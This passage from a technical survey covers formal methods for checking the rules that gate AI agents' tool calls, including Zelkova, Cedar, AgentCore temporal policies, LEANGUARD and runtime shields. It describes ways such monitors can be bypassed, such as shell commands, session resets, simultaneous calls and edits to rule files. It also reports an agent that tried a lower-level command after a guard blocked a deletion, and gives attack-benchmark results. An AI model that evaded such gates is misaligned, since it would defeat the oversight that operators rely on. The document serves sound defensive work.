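Amazon's checks for agents grew out of earlier work on who can reach data in its cloud. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates AWS access policies into formulas about who is making a request, what they want to do and which resource they want to use. As in Cedar, a request is allowed only if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does.

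In one example, two policies control access to a university course folder. The first lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. The second lets everybody read everything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova proves that the second policy allows everything the first one does. But the second also lets a stranger read the answers, because its deny statement applies only to students.

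Zelkova's users write a property as another policy, so they don't have to learn a second language for properties. If the university wants all reading to happen from its own network, an administrator writes a policy that allows reading only from there and allows every other action from anywhere. Zelkova then checks whether the real policy allows anything that this one doesn't.

In another example, a policy accepts a message if its source, when given, is a particular trusted one. A sender who gives no source satisfies this condition, so anybody can send messages. Zelkova includes a variable for whether each value exists, so it correctly marks the policy as open to anyone.

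AWS identifies each resource by a unique piece of text, so the problem of one file with many paths doesn't arise for Zelkova. But a policy can contain patterns in which `*` stands for any characters, and a simple translation into "begins with" and "ends with" can accept text that the pattern doesn't match. For example, "abc" begins with "ab" and ends with "bc", but it doesn't match `ab*bc` because the two parts would have to share the letter b. Zelkova has to exclude such overlaps explicitly.

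The solvers of the time could not always handle more complicated patterns. Neither Z3 nor CVC4, another general SMT solver, could determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. A person can see that none does, because the second pattern is less strict. Backes and colleagues built a third solver for such patterns, ran all three in parallel and used the first answer. In a sample of two million checks, the new solver was fastest only 525 times, but in those cases the other two would often never have finished.

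Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, including translation time. It returns "unknown" if the solvers time out or a policy contains something it can't handle. These checks can run whenever a policy changes. When a request arrives, a separate program compares it with the policies without using a solver.

### Cedar, a language built for analysis

Zelkova's designers had to work with an existing language, but Cedar's could leave out features that solvers handle badly. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a translation into SMT that is sound, complete and decidable. Sound here means the analysis never approves a false property, and complete means it never reports a counterexample that couldn't occur. Decidable means a procedure exists that always reaches an answer, although it may take a long time.

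Groups were difficult to translate for the solver. Suppose a rule applies only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Cedar's data can't contain such a loop, but a solver without that information would report it as a possible case. The translation by Cutler and colleagues prevents this false alarm by ruling out loops only among the people, teams and resources that the rule's text refers to. This is enough because a rule can access only those. It also avoids stating that no team ever belongs to itself, since statements about all possible teams can make a solver time out or answer "unknown".

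They tested the analysis on three sample applications by splitting rules that covered a list of actions into separate rules for each action, then checking whether the two versions were equivalent. Translation and solving together took about 45 to 134 milliseconds. The rewrite was correct at first, but stopped being correct when someone added a new action under one of the listed actions, because the original rule covered the added action and the separate rules didn't. A team that groups its tools would similarly have to repeat the check whenever it adds a tool.

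Deciding a single request is much faster. The median time was 4 to 5 microseconds for a document-sharing application, roughly ten thousand times less than the analysis, and about 11 microseconds for a code-hosting application. These times apply when the rules and data are already in memory.

According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), if evaluating a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule. This could let a call through if the rule is a forbid, whereas ignoring a permit can only make the gate stricter. Cedar's validator prevents most such errors by checking the rules in advance against a description of the data. The SMT translation includes the remaining errors, such as a sum too large for Cedar's number format, as possible outcomes, so a check can find a forbid that fails in this way.

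### Cedar rules for agents

In December 2025, Amazon announced Policy in AgentCore, which applies Cedar rules to agents' tool calls. It became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

Before deployment, the software checks that the rules use real tools and arguments, then analyses what the rules do. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of fault this analysis finds: rules that allow everything, rules that deny everything, and rules that have no effect. In an example from AWS, a permit requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member because someone wrote "and" instead of "or". Another permit allows a bulk discount if an order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which includes every order.

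A third example compares two versions of a discount rule. The old version excludes limited-edition products, while the new one excludes them only in orders of more than 200 items. The analysis reports the new rule as more permissive, even though the added condition makes it look stricter, because the condition narrows an exclusion. For example, the new rule allows an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked.

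A gateway's use of Cedar doesn't show that anyone has analysed its rules, because administrators can skip part of the checking. AWS's *Policy create and update* explains that the check of tools and arguments always runs, but the analysis of what the rules do together runs only in a strict mode, where any finding makes the operation fail. AWS's *BedrockAgentCoreControl / Client / create_policy* lists the alternative, which is to ignore all findings. There can be good reasons to ignore them. For example, the tutorial with the 500-dollar rule also contains an emergency rule that forbids all refunds, and a check for rules that deny everything might well flag it.

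The gateway evaluates the Cedar rules against each call, which Amazon says takes milliseconds. This is longer than the microseconds that Cutler and colleagues measured, probably because the gateway does other work as well. The gateway also works out which tools the rules would always deny and leaves them off the list the agent receives. Cedar evaluates each call without the history of earlier ones, but InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports on an extension that can use it.

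AWS also sells a service that uses a solver to check individual statements by a chatbot. Language models first translate the statement into numbers and conditions. Several translations run in parallel, and if they disagree, the service reports that the statement is ambiguous. In an example from Buliani and colleagues, the chatbot tells a customer that $30,000 down on a $350,000 house qualifies for a conventional mortgage. The solver rejects the statement because the down payment is 8.57% of the price and the lender's rules require 20%. This check covers one statement, whereas the analysis of Cedar rules covers every possible call.

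### Greenlight

AWS introduced Greenlight as a preview in December 2026. It drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls, and people then approve the rules. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* reports that before deployment, Greenlight looks for conflicting rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. The service also shows which recorded calls a proposed change would have blocked, much like the replay Yu and colleagues used.

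Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that the analysis covers combinations of permissions. For example, an agent that may read customer records and send emails could leak data even though each permission looks reasonable on its own. Greenlight sends approved rules to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, which blocks any call that breaks them. The analysis returns a counterexample when it finds a violation, though Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* notes that Greenlight's proofs apply only to what the customer has modelled. AWS does not seem to have published running times for Greenlight yet.

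The company's sales argument deserves some caution. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that an agent with a 0.1% error rate would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. (The figure is closer to 37% if the errors are independent.) But a gate can prevent only errors that break a rule, so it would not stop an agent from choosing the wrong flight among those the rules allow.

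### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on what kind of data the rules read. The sizes in this table are rough guides, because the time a check takes depends as much on how the conditions interact as on their number.

| Method | Yes-or-no conditions | Other data | Certificate | Risk of getting no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain enumeration | up to about 25 | short lists of values | the full table, which anyone can recompute | none at this size, but each condition doubles the time |
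| Decision diagrams | dozens, sometimes hundreds | short lists of values | usually none that is simpler than rebuilding the diagram | memory can run out if the variables are in a bad order |
| Gröbner bases | perhaps a few dozen | a prime number of truth values | multipliers, which anyone can check by multiplying | memory can run out |
| SAT | thousands | whole numbers in binary | the list of learned clauses | a timeout is possible but unlikely for ordinary rules |
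| SMT | hundreds or more | amounts, dates, text, sets | some solvers provide one for some kinds of data | timeouts and "unknown", especially with text patterns and statements about all possible objects |

For a small shop, plain enumeration is often enough, even with amounts. If the rules compare the amount only with 100 and 500 dollars, the shop needs to try just one amount from each of five cases: below 100, exactly 100, between 100 and 500, exactly 500, and above 500. All amounts within a case get the same decision. This method stops working when a rule compares two amounts that both vary, such as "a refund may not exceed what the customer paid", but an SMT solver can handle that rule directly.

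Decision diagrams are useful for answering many questions about the same yes-or-no rules. Building the diagram may be slow, but comparing versions of the rules afterwards is easy, because equivalent rule sets give the same diagram if the variables are in the same order. A SAT solver is the more natural choice for a single question about a large set of such rules.

If an outside auditor has to accept the result, Gröbner bases have an advantage for small rule sets, because the auditor may be able to check a short certificate by hand, like the factor c in the shop's proof. SAT certificates can be far too long for a person to read, but small programs can check them. An SMT checker also has to handle arithmetic and text, so it helps to find out in advance whether the solver can produce a certificate for the kinds of data the rules use.

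For most agents that handle money, messages or files, SMT is probably the best default, preferably with a restricted language such as Cedar. Published solving times are well under a second, so the shop can repeat the check after every edit. If the solver returns "unknown", the shop can try a second solver, as Zelkova does, or replace a complicated text pattern with a fixed list of allowed values. The shop should keep the old rules until one of these produces a proof.

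## Checking sequences of calls

The checks so far treat each call on its own, but calls that are harmless individually can together do something the shop would never allow. As in the Greenlight example, the support agent could look up a customer's bank details and then email them to a stranger without either call breaking a rule. Similarly, suppose the gate limits each refund to 500 dollars, but a daily limit of 1,000 dollars appears only in the shop's written policy. Three refunds of 400 dollars in one day would each pass the gate, even though they total 1,200 dollars.

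AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives three more examples. One agent looks up a customer, makes up a different account number and transfers money to it. Another keeps trading in a loop after its total exposure has passed the risk limit. A third approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds.

### Turning history into state

The remedy is to record the relevant part of the history and add it to the case as one more condition. Preventing the leak requires only one yes-or-no fact, h, which means "the agent has read a confidential record in this session". The value of h starts as false and becomes h ∨ r after each call, where r means that the call reads a confidential record. The new rule forbids sending an email while h is true.

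The same rule can be a formula about the past, such as "forbid sending if the agent has ever read a confidential record", and LEANGUARD's rule language has operators for this. It can also be an automaton, which is a list of states with the moves between them:

| Current state | Agent reads a confidential record | Agent sends an email | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing read | go to "record read" | stay | stay |
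| record read | stay | go to "violation" | stay |
| violation | stay | stay | stay |

A program can now check the gate against the automaton. It starts in "nothing read", lists every state that an allowed call can lead to, and repeats this from each new state until no more appear. If the gate has the new rule, the search finds only "nothing read" and "record read". The result holds for sessions of any length, because a longer session can only return to these two states. Without the rule, the search reaches "violation" after two calls, which are the counterexample.

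Extra facts about the history multiply the states, so the shop should record only what its rules need.

### Bounded and unbounded results

A solver can also search all sequences of calls up to a chosen length. For the refunds, let s be the total refunded so far today, starting at 0. The solver gets one copy of the variables for each call, so after two refunds s is x₁ + x₂. It looks for amounts that the gate allows and that bring s above 1,000 dollars. For one or two refunds it returns "unsatisfiable", since each refund is at most 500 dollars. For three it finds a counterexample, such as 400, 400 and 400.

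A bounded result covers only sequences up to the chosen length, as in the study of the calendar agent by Doshi and colleagues. A check of sequences of up to two calls can therefore be correct but miss a fault that takes three calls to appear. Bounded checking is still a good way to find faults, because many of them show up within a few calls.

Suppose the shop adds a rule that forbids a refund of x dollars when s + x is above 1,000. It can prove that the total never exceeds the limit, however many refunds there are, with two queries:

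1. Is the starting total above 1,000?
2. Is there a total of at most 1,000 and an allowed refund that together come to more than 1,000?

The answer to the first is no because the total starts at 0, and the answer to the second is no because the new rule forbids any such refund. By induction, the limit holds after every call. (As before, the rules must also exclude negative refunds, which would lower the total.)

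Induction can fail even when the property is true. Suppose the gate instead counts refunds and allows at most ten a day, each of up to 100 dollars. The total can't exceed 1,000 dollars, but the second query still has a solution in which the total is 950 after three refunds and a fourth refund of 100 brings it to 1,050. Three refunds can never total more than 300 dollars, but the query doesn't include this fact. Proving the stronger property "after n refunds the total is at most 100n, and n is at most 10" solves the problem, because each new refund adds at most 100 to the total and exactly 1 to n. Finding such a property can take a person some thought, though software can sometimes find one.

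### Temporal policies in commercial gates

In August 2026, AWS added temporal policies to its AgentCore gate. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes them as rules that permit or forbid a call depending on earlier events in the same session, within a set time window. They can require an approval before an action, limit how often an action runs, or keep a running total below a threshold. AWS's *ICYMI* (2026) also describes rules on how fresh data must be and on values that must match between calls. A matching rule could stop the transfer to the made-up account by requiring the account number to equal the one the lookup returned.

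AWS explains that the history covers only one session, and that the customer's software has to generate the session's ID and send it with every request. If the engine contains a temporal policy, requests without an ID fail. A shop that starts a new session for each conversation therefore can't enforce a daily limit this way, since the agent could refund 1,000 dollars in every conversation. The agent also must not be able to choose the ID, because starting a new session would reset h to false even if the agent had saved the confidential record in its notes.

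Timing can also defeat a rule. InfoQ reports an example from AWS in which an agent issues three transfers of $2,000 at once, under a cap of $5,000. A policy that adds up the responses to earlier transfers allows all three because no responses have arrived yet, while a policy that adds up the requests denies the third. The induction proof above assumed that s goes up as soon as the gate allows a refund, so it would not apply to a gate that waits for the response before increasing s.

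According to InfoQ, temporal policies can take longer to evaluate as the event log grows, and Cedar's automated analysis does not support them. A team that uses them can enforce rules about sequences of calls but loses the proofs described in the previous section. It may be able to keep both by having trusted code maintain a running total and pass it to an ordinary Cedar rule as a number. The solver can then analyse the rule, but the team has to check separately that the code updates the total correctly.

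### Eight kinds of failure

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies what a monitor must observe to catch violations that consist entirely of allowed calls. The paper derives eight classes of failure from five concerns: the user's intent, the purpose of the task, where information came from, what the user consented to, and delegated authority. It defines nine levels of monitor. The lowest observes nothing useful, and each level above it observes one more kind of information and catches one more class of failure.

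| Class of failure | What the monitor needs to observe |
|---|---|
| An action falls outside the user's task | an approximation of the user's intent |
| Labelled data goes to a use outside the purpose | labels for data and purpose |
| Output derives from a source it may not use | a record of where information came from |
| One disclosure exceeds the user's consent | the consent that applies to each action |
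| An agent uses delegated authority without a fresh check | the delegated authority and when someone last checked it |
| Several disclosures together exceed the user's consent | running totals |
| Labelled data flows into a restricted output | transfers between domains |
| A disclosure depends on information outside the purpose | two runs side by side |

To test the table, Pandey and colleagues built a solver-based program, AL-SYNTH. For each of the 72 combinations of monitor and class, it looked for a sequence of calls that breaks the policy without being caught by the monitor, even though each call passes its own check. A second program, which tried every sequence by brute force, agreed with AL-SYNTH on all 72. This makes errors in the solver's formulas unlikely, but it doesn't show that the small models resemble a real deployment. Where AL-SYNTH found no such sequence, the result holds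 only up to the length it searched.

They also timed the solver on one model with 11 actions. As the sequence length increased from three to seven calls, the number of counterexamples grew from 1 to 29,337, and the time to list them all grew from 0.02 to 118 seconds. Finding a single shortest counterexample took at most about 0.07 seconds, even when the search went up to twelve calls. This second time is more relevant to someone repairing a rule set, who usually needs only one counterexample at a time.

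### A violation that no single run contains

The last row of the table is unusual because the violation only shows up when two runs are compared. A scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the user is free at the same times, but the busy slot is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Either offer would be fine alone, but the difference between them shows that the offer depended on why the user was busy, so an outsider could learn something about the reason.

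Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any violation of this kind. The policy requires two runs with the same free times to lead to the same offer. A single run always satisfies this, since it can only be compared with itself. A monitor without false alarms must therefore accept every run, including both runs in every violating pair. Adding more history to the state doesn't help, because the missing information is in a different run.

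The remaining options are to accept false alarms, audit many runs offline, or compare runs while the agent works. A solver can compare runs of a model by taking two copies of the system, setting their free times equal, and searching for a case where their offers differ. A designer can also prevent the problem by giving the assistant only the free times, not the reasons, when it writes its offer.

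In a test of nine language models as judges, eight never blocked a step in such a pair of runs when given one call at a time, and the ninth blocked one in 3 of 30 trials. When given both runs, eight of the models flagged the pair in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no leak in 80 scheduling episodes. The first analysis had reported a hidden signal because a script counted a word, but the slots offered were identical. Anyone who compares runs has to decide beforehand which differences matter.

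A guard that keeps the right state works well against failures within one run. Pandey and colleagues gave a live agent, Qwen3-30B, a calendar task in which its disclosures could gradually exceed what the user had agreed to. The agent disclosed too much in 22 of 60 runs without a guard and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each call with the task's purpose. It never did so with a guard that tracked the total disclosed, and that guard blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Gemma-4 never exceeded the user's consent, even without a guard.

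### Searching a workflow graph

Some agents follow a fixed workflow, which developers write as a graph. The nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and the arrows show which steps can follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts this graph from four common agent frameworks and checks it before the agent runs.

Some checks need only the graph. In one example, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so these emails are never sent. The program finds the dead end and returns the path to it. To check that no path reaches a sensitive tool without human approval, the program deletes the human steps from the graph and looks for a path from the start to the tool. Any path it finds bypasses the approval.

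To check rules about order, the program turns each rule into an automaton and searches pairs of a graph step and an automaton state. The largest search in the study had at most 24 pairs, from a graph with 12 steps and an automaton with two states. As with the search for leaks, the result is unbounded. Once no new pairs appear, the search has covered every path, including those that repeat a loop any number of times.

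The search can raise false alarms because it treats every branch as possible, even if the conditions on two branches can't both be true. Xavier and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. If the graph is right, the search can't miss a real violation, since every real run follows some path in the graph.

They wrote 18 workflows with typical mistakes included on purpose and tested the program on them. It found structural defects in five and found that ten had no human approval step, although some of those ten arguably didn't need one. It also found a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not revealed. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps. The study gives no timing on that graph for rules about order, and the 18 workflows had only 5 to 12 steps each.

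One rule requires a human review after an email is drafted, but the automaton reports a violation only if a second draft comes before the review. A workflow that drafts one email, skips the review and ends would pass. The graph can also be wrong. For one framework, the program recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it treats a step called "manager approval" as a call to the model.

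A graph shows the order of steps but not whether each step produces what the next one needs. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) gives each step a contract stating what must be true before it and what will be true after it. It uses Lean to prove that earlier steps establish everything a later step requires. The proof assumes that the model fulfils the contract at every step, so a separate check examines actual runs for steps where it didn't.

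The shop's refund agent has no fixed workflow, because the model can choose any tool at any time. The agent's workflow graph would connect every tool to every other, so only the gate's rules would limit the sequences. The search then has to run over the gate's state, as with h and s.

### Deciding whether two programs are equivalent

Suppose the shop does have a script around its agent, and someone rewrites it to make it shorter. Kleene algebra with tests can decide whether the old and new versions always do the same thing. It has actions, such as p and q, and tests, which are yes-or-no conditions. Writing two items next to each other means doing one after the other, + means a choice, and * means repeating something any number of times, including zero. A test lets the program continue only if it is true. As Kappé, Silva and Wagemaker (2025), in *Kleene Algebra*, explain, this is enough to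 express the usual building blocks of a program:

- "if a then p else q" is ap + (¬a)q
- "while a do p" is (ap)*(¬a)

The tests follow the ordinary laws of logic, so a(¬a) = 0, where 0 is a program that can never finish. Here x + x = x, unlike in the polynomials used earlier, where x + x = 0.

The algebra can also express the rule against leaks. Let r be reading a confidential record, s sending an email, and t the test "the agent has read a confidential record". Reading always makes t true, so r = rt. The gate allows sending only if t is false, which turns s into (¬t)s. Reading and then sending becomes

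r(¬t)s = rt(¬t)s = r0s = 0,

so that sequence can't happen.

Kappé and colleagues prove that two programs with loops are equivalent, and their example can be applied to a queue of refunds. While orders remain, the first program refunds the next order if the customer has confirmed it, and otherwise asks the customer. The second program starts by refunding orders for as long as the next one is confirmed. Then, while orders remain, it asks the customer about the next one and goes back to refunding confirmed orders.

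Software compares the two programs by going through the possible values of the tests. If a and b are both true, both programs do p. If a is true and b is false, both do q. If a is false, both stop. After p or q, what remains of each program is equivalent to the whole program, so no new comparisons arise and the two are equivalent. The proof covers queues of any length. Kappé and colleagues also derive the result from the algebraic laws, but that takes several well-chosen intermediate steps, whereas software can do the comparison mechanically.

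The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so no fast method for all cases is known. In *Outrunning Big KATs*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) restrict the programs to "if" and "while" and use a SAT solver to handle many combinations of test values at once. Their method works on programs with thousands of tests and actions, and it exposed a bug in Ghidra, a widely used tool that turns compiled programs back into readable code. Neither work applies the algebra to AI agents. The algebra seems best suited to fixed scripts, and it does not account for a refund's amount unless a test depends on it.

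### Passing authority from agent to agent

An agent can also delegate part of its task to another agent, which may have tools that the first one lacks. If the second agent could use all its tools on the first one's behalf, the first could get around its rules by delegating. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by combining the permissions of both agents at every handover. The delegated task gets only the tools that both agents have and the smaller of their two budgets. If either agent needs human approval for an action, so does the delegated task.

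Suppose the support agent can look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. It delegates a task to a bookkeeping agent that can normally look up orders, issue refunds and delete records. For this task, the bookkeeping agent can only look up orders and issue refunds. If it delegates further to an agent that can normally look up orders and send emails, that last agent can only look up orders. It can't send emails for this task because the bookkeeping agent can't, even though the first and last agents both have that permission.

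The proof that authority can only narrow takes a few lines. Let T₀, T₁, …, Tₖ be the tool sets of the agents along a chain. The tools available at the end are

T = T₀ ∩ T₁ ∩ … ∩ Tₖ.

T is the intersection of T₀ through Tₖ, so every tool in T belongs to each of those sets. The last agent therefore can't use a tool that an earlier agent lacks. Adding another agent replaces T with T ∩ Tₖ₊₁, which is a subset of T, so extending the chain never adds tools. Tripathi and colleagues also prove that the combination is no stricter than necessary, because any set of tools that stays within every agent's limits is a subset of each Tᵢ and therefore of T.

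When an agent delegates to several others at once, the smaller-budget rule alone doesn't keep their combined budgets within the original limit. If the agent has 1,000 dollars left and starts three others, the rule could give each of them 1,000. The system therefore has to reserve each agent's share before that agent starts, and the shares plus what the first agent keeps must total no more than 1,000.

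Like the earlier proofs, the theorem assumes that the gate's facts are correct. In an evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of the events that violated policy. Tripathi and colleagues suggest that errors in those facts, such as a misclassified document, explain remaining failures. Narrowing also doesn't prevent the leak from the start of this section. If every agent in a chain can read records and send emails, the last one can still do both, so the gate still needs a rule about the sequence.

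### Shields over abstract states

In the examples so far, a call always has the same effect on the state. Real tools can fail or have several outcomes, so it may only be possible to limit the probability of harm. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) limits it with a shield, a table that lists the types of call permitted in each state. Stopping and handing over to a human is always permitted. The state consists of a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder and whether it has confirmation.

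The calculation assumes the worst possible agent behind the shield. With one call left, the risk in a state is the highest chance of harm from any permitted call. With two calls left, it also includes the risk in whatever state follows the first call. If the most dangerous permitted call has a 2% chance of harm and otherwise leaves the state unchanged, the risk is 2% with one call left and 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.96% with two. Since this is the worst case over all agents, the result still holds when someone replaces the language model.

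The exact probabilities are usually unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of earlier runs and allow for error. If the logs contain too few examples of a call in some state, they assume its worst possible outcome. The guarantee then has two numbers: with a confidence of, say, 95%, the probability of harm within a fixed number of calls is below a chosen limit. It is a bounded result, and it depends on these assumptions:

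- The next state depends only on the current state and the call, regardless of anything earlier.
- Harm is permanent, so the state always records it.
- The agent can stop safely at any point before harm occurs.
- The tools respond in the same way whichever agent calls them.
- Someone has listed every possible outcome of each call.

The first assumption is the hardest to justify. Baheri and Wei test it by checking whether an earlier state helps to predict the next one. When they removed the fact about confirmation from their file-system example, the test detected a problem in four of seven combinations of state and call. However, passing the test doesn't prove that the list of facts is complete.

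In the file-system example, a scripted agent and six versions of small Qwen2.5 models each ran for 150 episodes of up to ten calls. Some episodes contained a hidden instruction to delete and leak files. Without the shield, between zero and 84.7% of episodes ended in harm, depending on the agent. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes did. The largest model completed its task in 55.3% of episodes with or without the shield. One smaller model improved from 3.3% to 38.7% with the shield, because a refusal made it go back for the confirmation it had skipped.

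The logs used to build this shield contained no harmful episodes. A shield that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities calculated a risk of zero, but an agent built to cause harm succeeded against it every time. The cautious shield stopped that agent while forbidding only 4.2% of the combinations of state and call.

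## Enforcing the checked rules on every call

A proof that the shop's rules allow no unconfirmed write applies to the running system, including its refunds, only if five more conditions hold.

| Condition | How it can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Every consequential call passes through the gate | the agent reaches the payment system another way, such as through a shell command | the payment records contain a refund for which the gate has no decision |
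| The gate computes the decision that the proof is about | the gate's code has a bug | the gate and the model of the rules disagree on the same input |
| The gate's facts are true and current | someone freezes the account just after the gate has read it | the facts stored with the decision differ from the database at the time of the refund |
| Errors lead to denial | the gate skips a forbid that it can't evaluate | the log has an allowed call next to an error |
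| The agent can't edit the rules | the agent's account can write to the rule file | the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, differs from that of the approved version |

Most of these signs appear only after a bad call has run, so the shop also needs ways to prevent the failures.

### Routes around the gate

Tools that can run arbitrary commands make the first condition hard to meet. *LEANGUARD* describes a gate that refuses any call whose effects it can't determine in advance. In one set of tests, the gate stopped 5,792 calls for this reason, almost half of them general shell commands. Refusing them is safe, but an agent that needs a shell can't work under such a gate.

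A tool can also do more than its declaration states. *Agenra* registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it had, and the gate let through an undeclared deletion even though it checked the declared effects correctly. The program that runs the tools must also respect the gate's refusals and use exactly the arguments that the gate checked.

### Facts that change after the check

The gate can rely on a fact that no longer applies. For example, a customer might confirm a refund of 80 dollars, and the agent might then issue the call with 400. Or a colleague might freeze an account just after the gate reads that it is in good standing.

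LEANGUARD ties each confirmation to the exact action, its arguments, the details the customer saw and a fingerprint of the relevant database state. The confirmation works only once and becomes invalid if any of these change. This solves the problem of the 400 dollars, but it can't fully prevent the second problem, because the account may still change in the short time between the gate's decision and the payment. The shop can prevent that by having the refund tool recheck the account in the same database transaction as the payment.

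Unfinished calls cause a related problem, as in AWS's example of three simultaneous transfers that together exceed a cap. LEANGUARD records a reservation before the tool runs, so a second call can't use the same single-use permission. The reservation remains if the outcome stays unknown. Agenra handles one call at a time and counts it against the agent's quota before the tool runs, even if the call then fails. This can annoy users, but it satisfies the assumption in the earlier proof about the daily limit that the total goes up as soon as the gate allows a refund.

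### Errors and protected rule files

Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error, whereas LEANGUARD denies the call if any relevant rule causes one. It also keeps errors separate from false values, which prevents the earlier problem, where a missing record let through a refund to a frozen account.

Protecting the rules from the agent is hard. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote verified software against specifications they were not allowed to change. The protection blocked edits through the file-editing tools, but a test showed that ordinary shell commands could still change the specification files. Philipp extended the protection to common shell commands, but it still ran under the agents' own account, so other programs could get around it. In the same project, a guard stopped an agent from deleting a leftover branch of the code, which the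 agent was only trying to clean up. The agent then tried a lower-level command that the guard didn't cover, and a separate permission check blocked it.

The shop should therefore store its rules where the agent's account cannot write. The gate can also compare the rule file's hash with the approved hash before it loads the rules.

### A gate with a proved evaluator

LEANGUARD runs its rules as programs in Lean. Besides permits and forbids, it has requirements, which must hold in addition to a permit. For a call and its context c, which includes the facts and the history, the gate's decision is

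allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ …) ∧ E,

where the p's are the permits that apply to the call, the r's the requirements and the f's the forbids, all evaluated on c. E means that none of them caused an error. Without the requirements and E, this would be Cedar's decision.

The researchers gave the rules a second definition in temporal logic, independent of the code. Under this definition, the rule "the agent must have looked up this order earlier" holds if the history contains an earlier lookup of the order. The researchers proved that for every formula and every history, the evaluator, a program that goes through the recorded events, returns true exactly when the definition holds. They then extended the proof to the whole decision, which gives their main theorem that if the gate returns "allow", the call satisfies the formula above as temporal logic defines it.

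Lean checks these proofs when someone builds the policy, so the gate doesn't have to construct a proof for each call. Because the theorem covers any rule set in the language, the shop could change its rules without proving the evaluator correct again, but it would still have to check the new rules.

The researchers used a language model to draft rules for the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, then corrected them by hand. This produced 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks.

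Without the gate, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. Most of these calls came too early, for example before the agent had identified the customer, or didn't fit the current state of the order or account. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented. With the gate, the agents executed no forbidden calls. The gate guarantees this result by running only the calls it allows, so its downsides are more informative.

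Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate only refused calls. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, and the remaining difference from 72.7% could be chance. The hints also made agents less likely to repeat a refused call, which they did after 22% of refusals with hints and 30% without.

Lean can also search for a way to repair a refused call. It found a repair for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by wrong argument values and proved that the rules allow each one. This took a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the order's original payment method. The researchers ran this search on recorded refusals, so the agents never received the repairs.

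The experiment also showed that a false fact can lead the gate to allow a call. A language model stood in for the screen on which customers confirm an action, and it sometimes made mistakes. In one case it recorded an approval without the customer's payment limit, and the gate then allowed the call, as the rules required.

### What caused the loss of ordinary tasks

The researchers also tested LEANGUARD on seven domains of DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Direct attacks put the malicious instruction in the prompt, and indirect ones hide it in something else the agent reads.

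| | No gate | With LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The large drop in ordinary tasks comes almost entirely from the permissions in this experiment. The gate required a specific grant for every effect, and the researchers issued grants only for reading the customer's own records and public data. An agent could not book a trip, trade a stock or send an email, even when the request was legitimate.

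The agents solved 1,918 ordinary cases without the gate but failed them with it. In 992 of these, all medical, the gate blocked the patient's registration, and most of the later calls failed because no patient existed. Another 810 needed a write for which nobody had issued a grant or approval. Missing data and effects that the gate couldn't determine account for 103 more. In the remaining 13, the gate never intervened, so chance explains the difference.

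The same restriction makes the protection look better than it would be in normal use, because an attack that needs a booking must fail if all bookings fail. Telecom gives the fairest comparison, since its ordinary tasks rarely need writes. Agents in telecom completed 75.3% of ordinary tasks with the gate and 75.1% without it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The experiment doesn't show how many attacks would succeed in travel or finance if the agent could make legitimate writes.

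### Permissions that run out

Agenra also runs proved Lean code for each call, but it focuses on permissions that the agent uses up. Every effect needs a matching permission from both the user and the application, and each permission has a quota. The gate checks the permissions in order and deducts from the quota of the first match that has any left.

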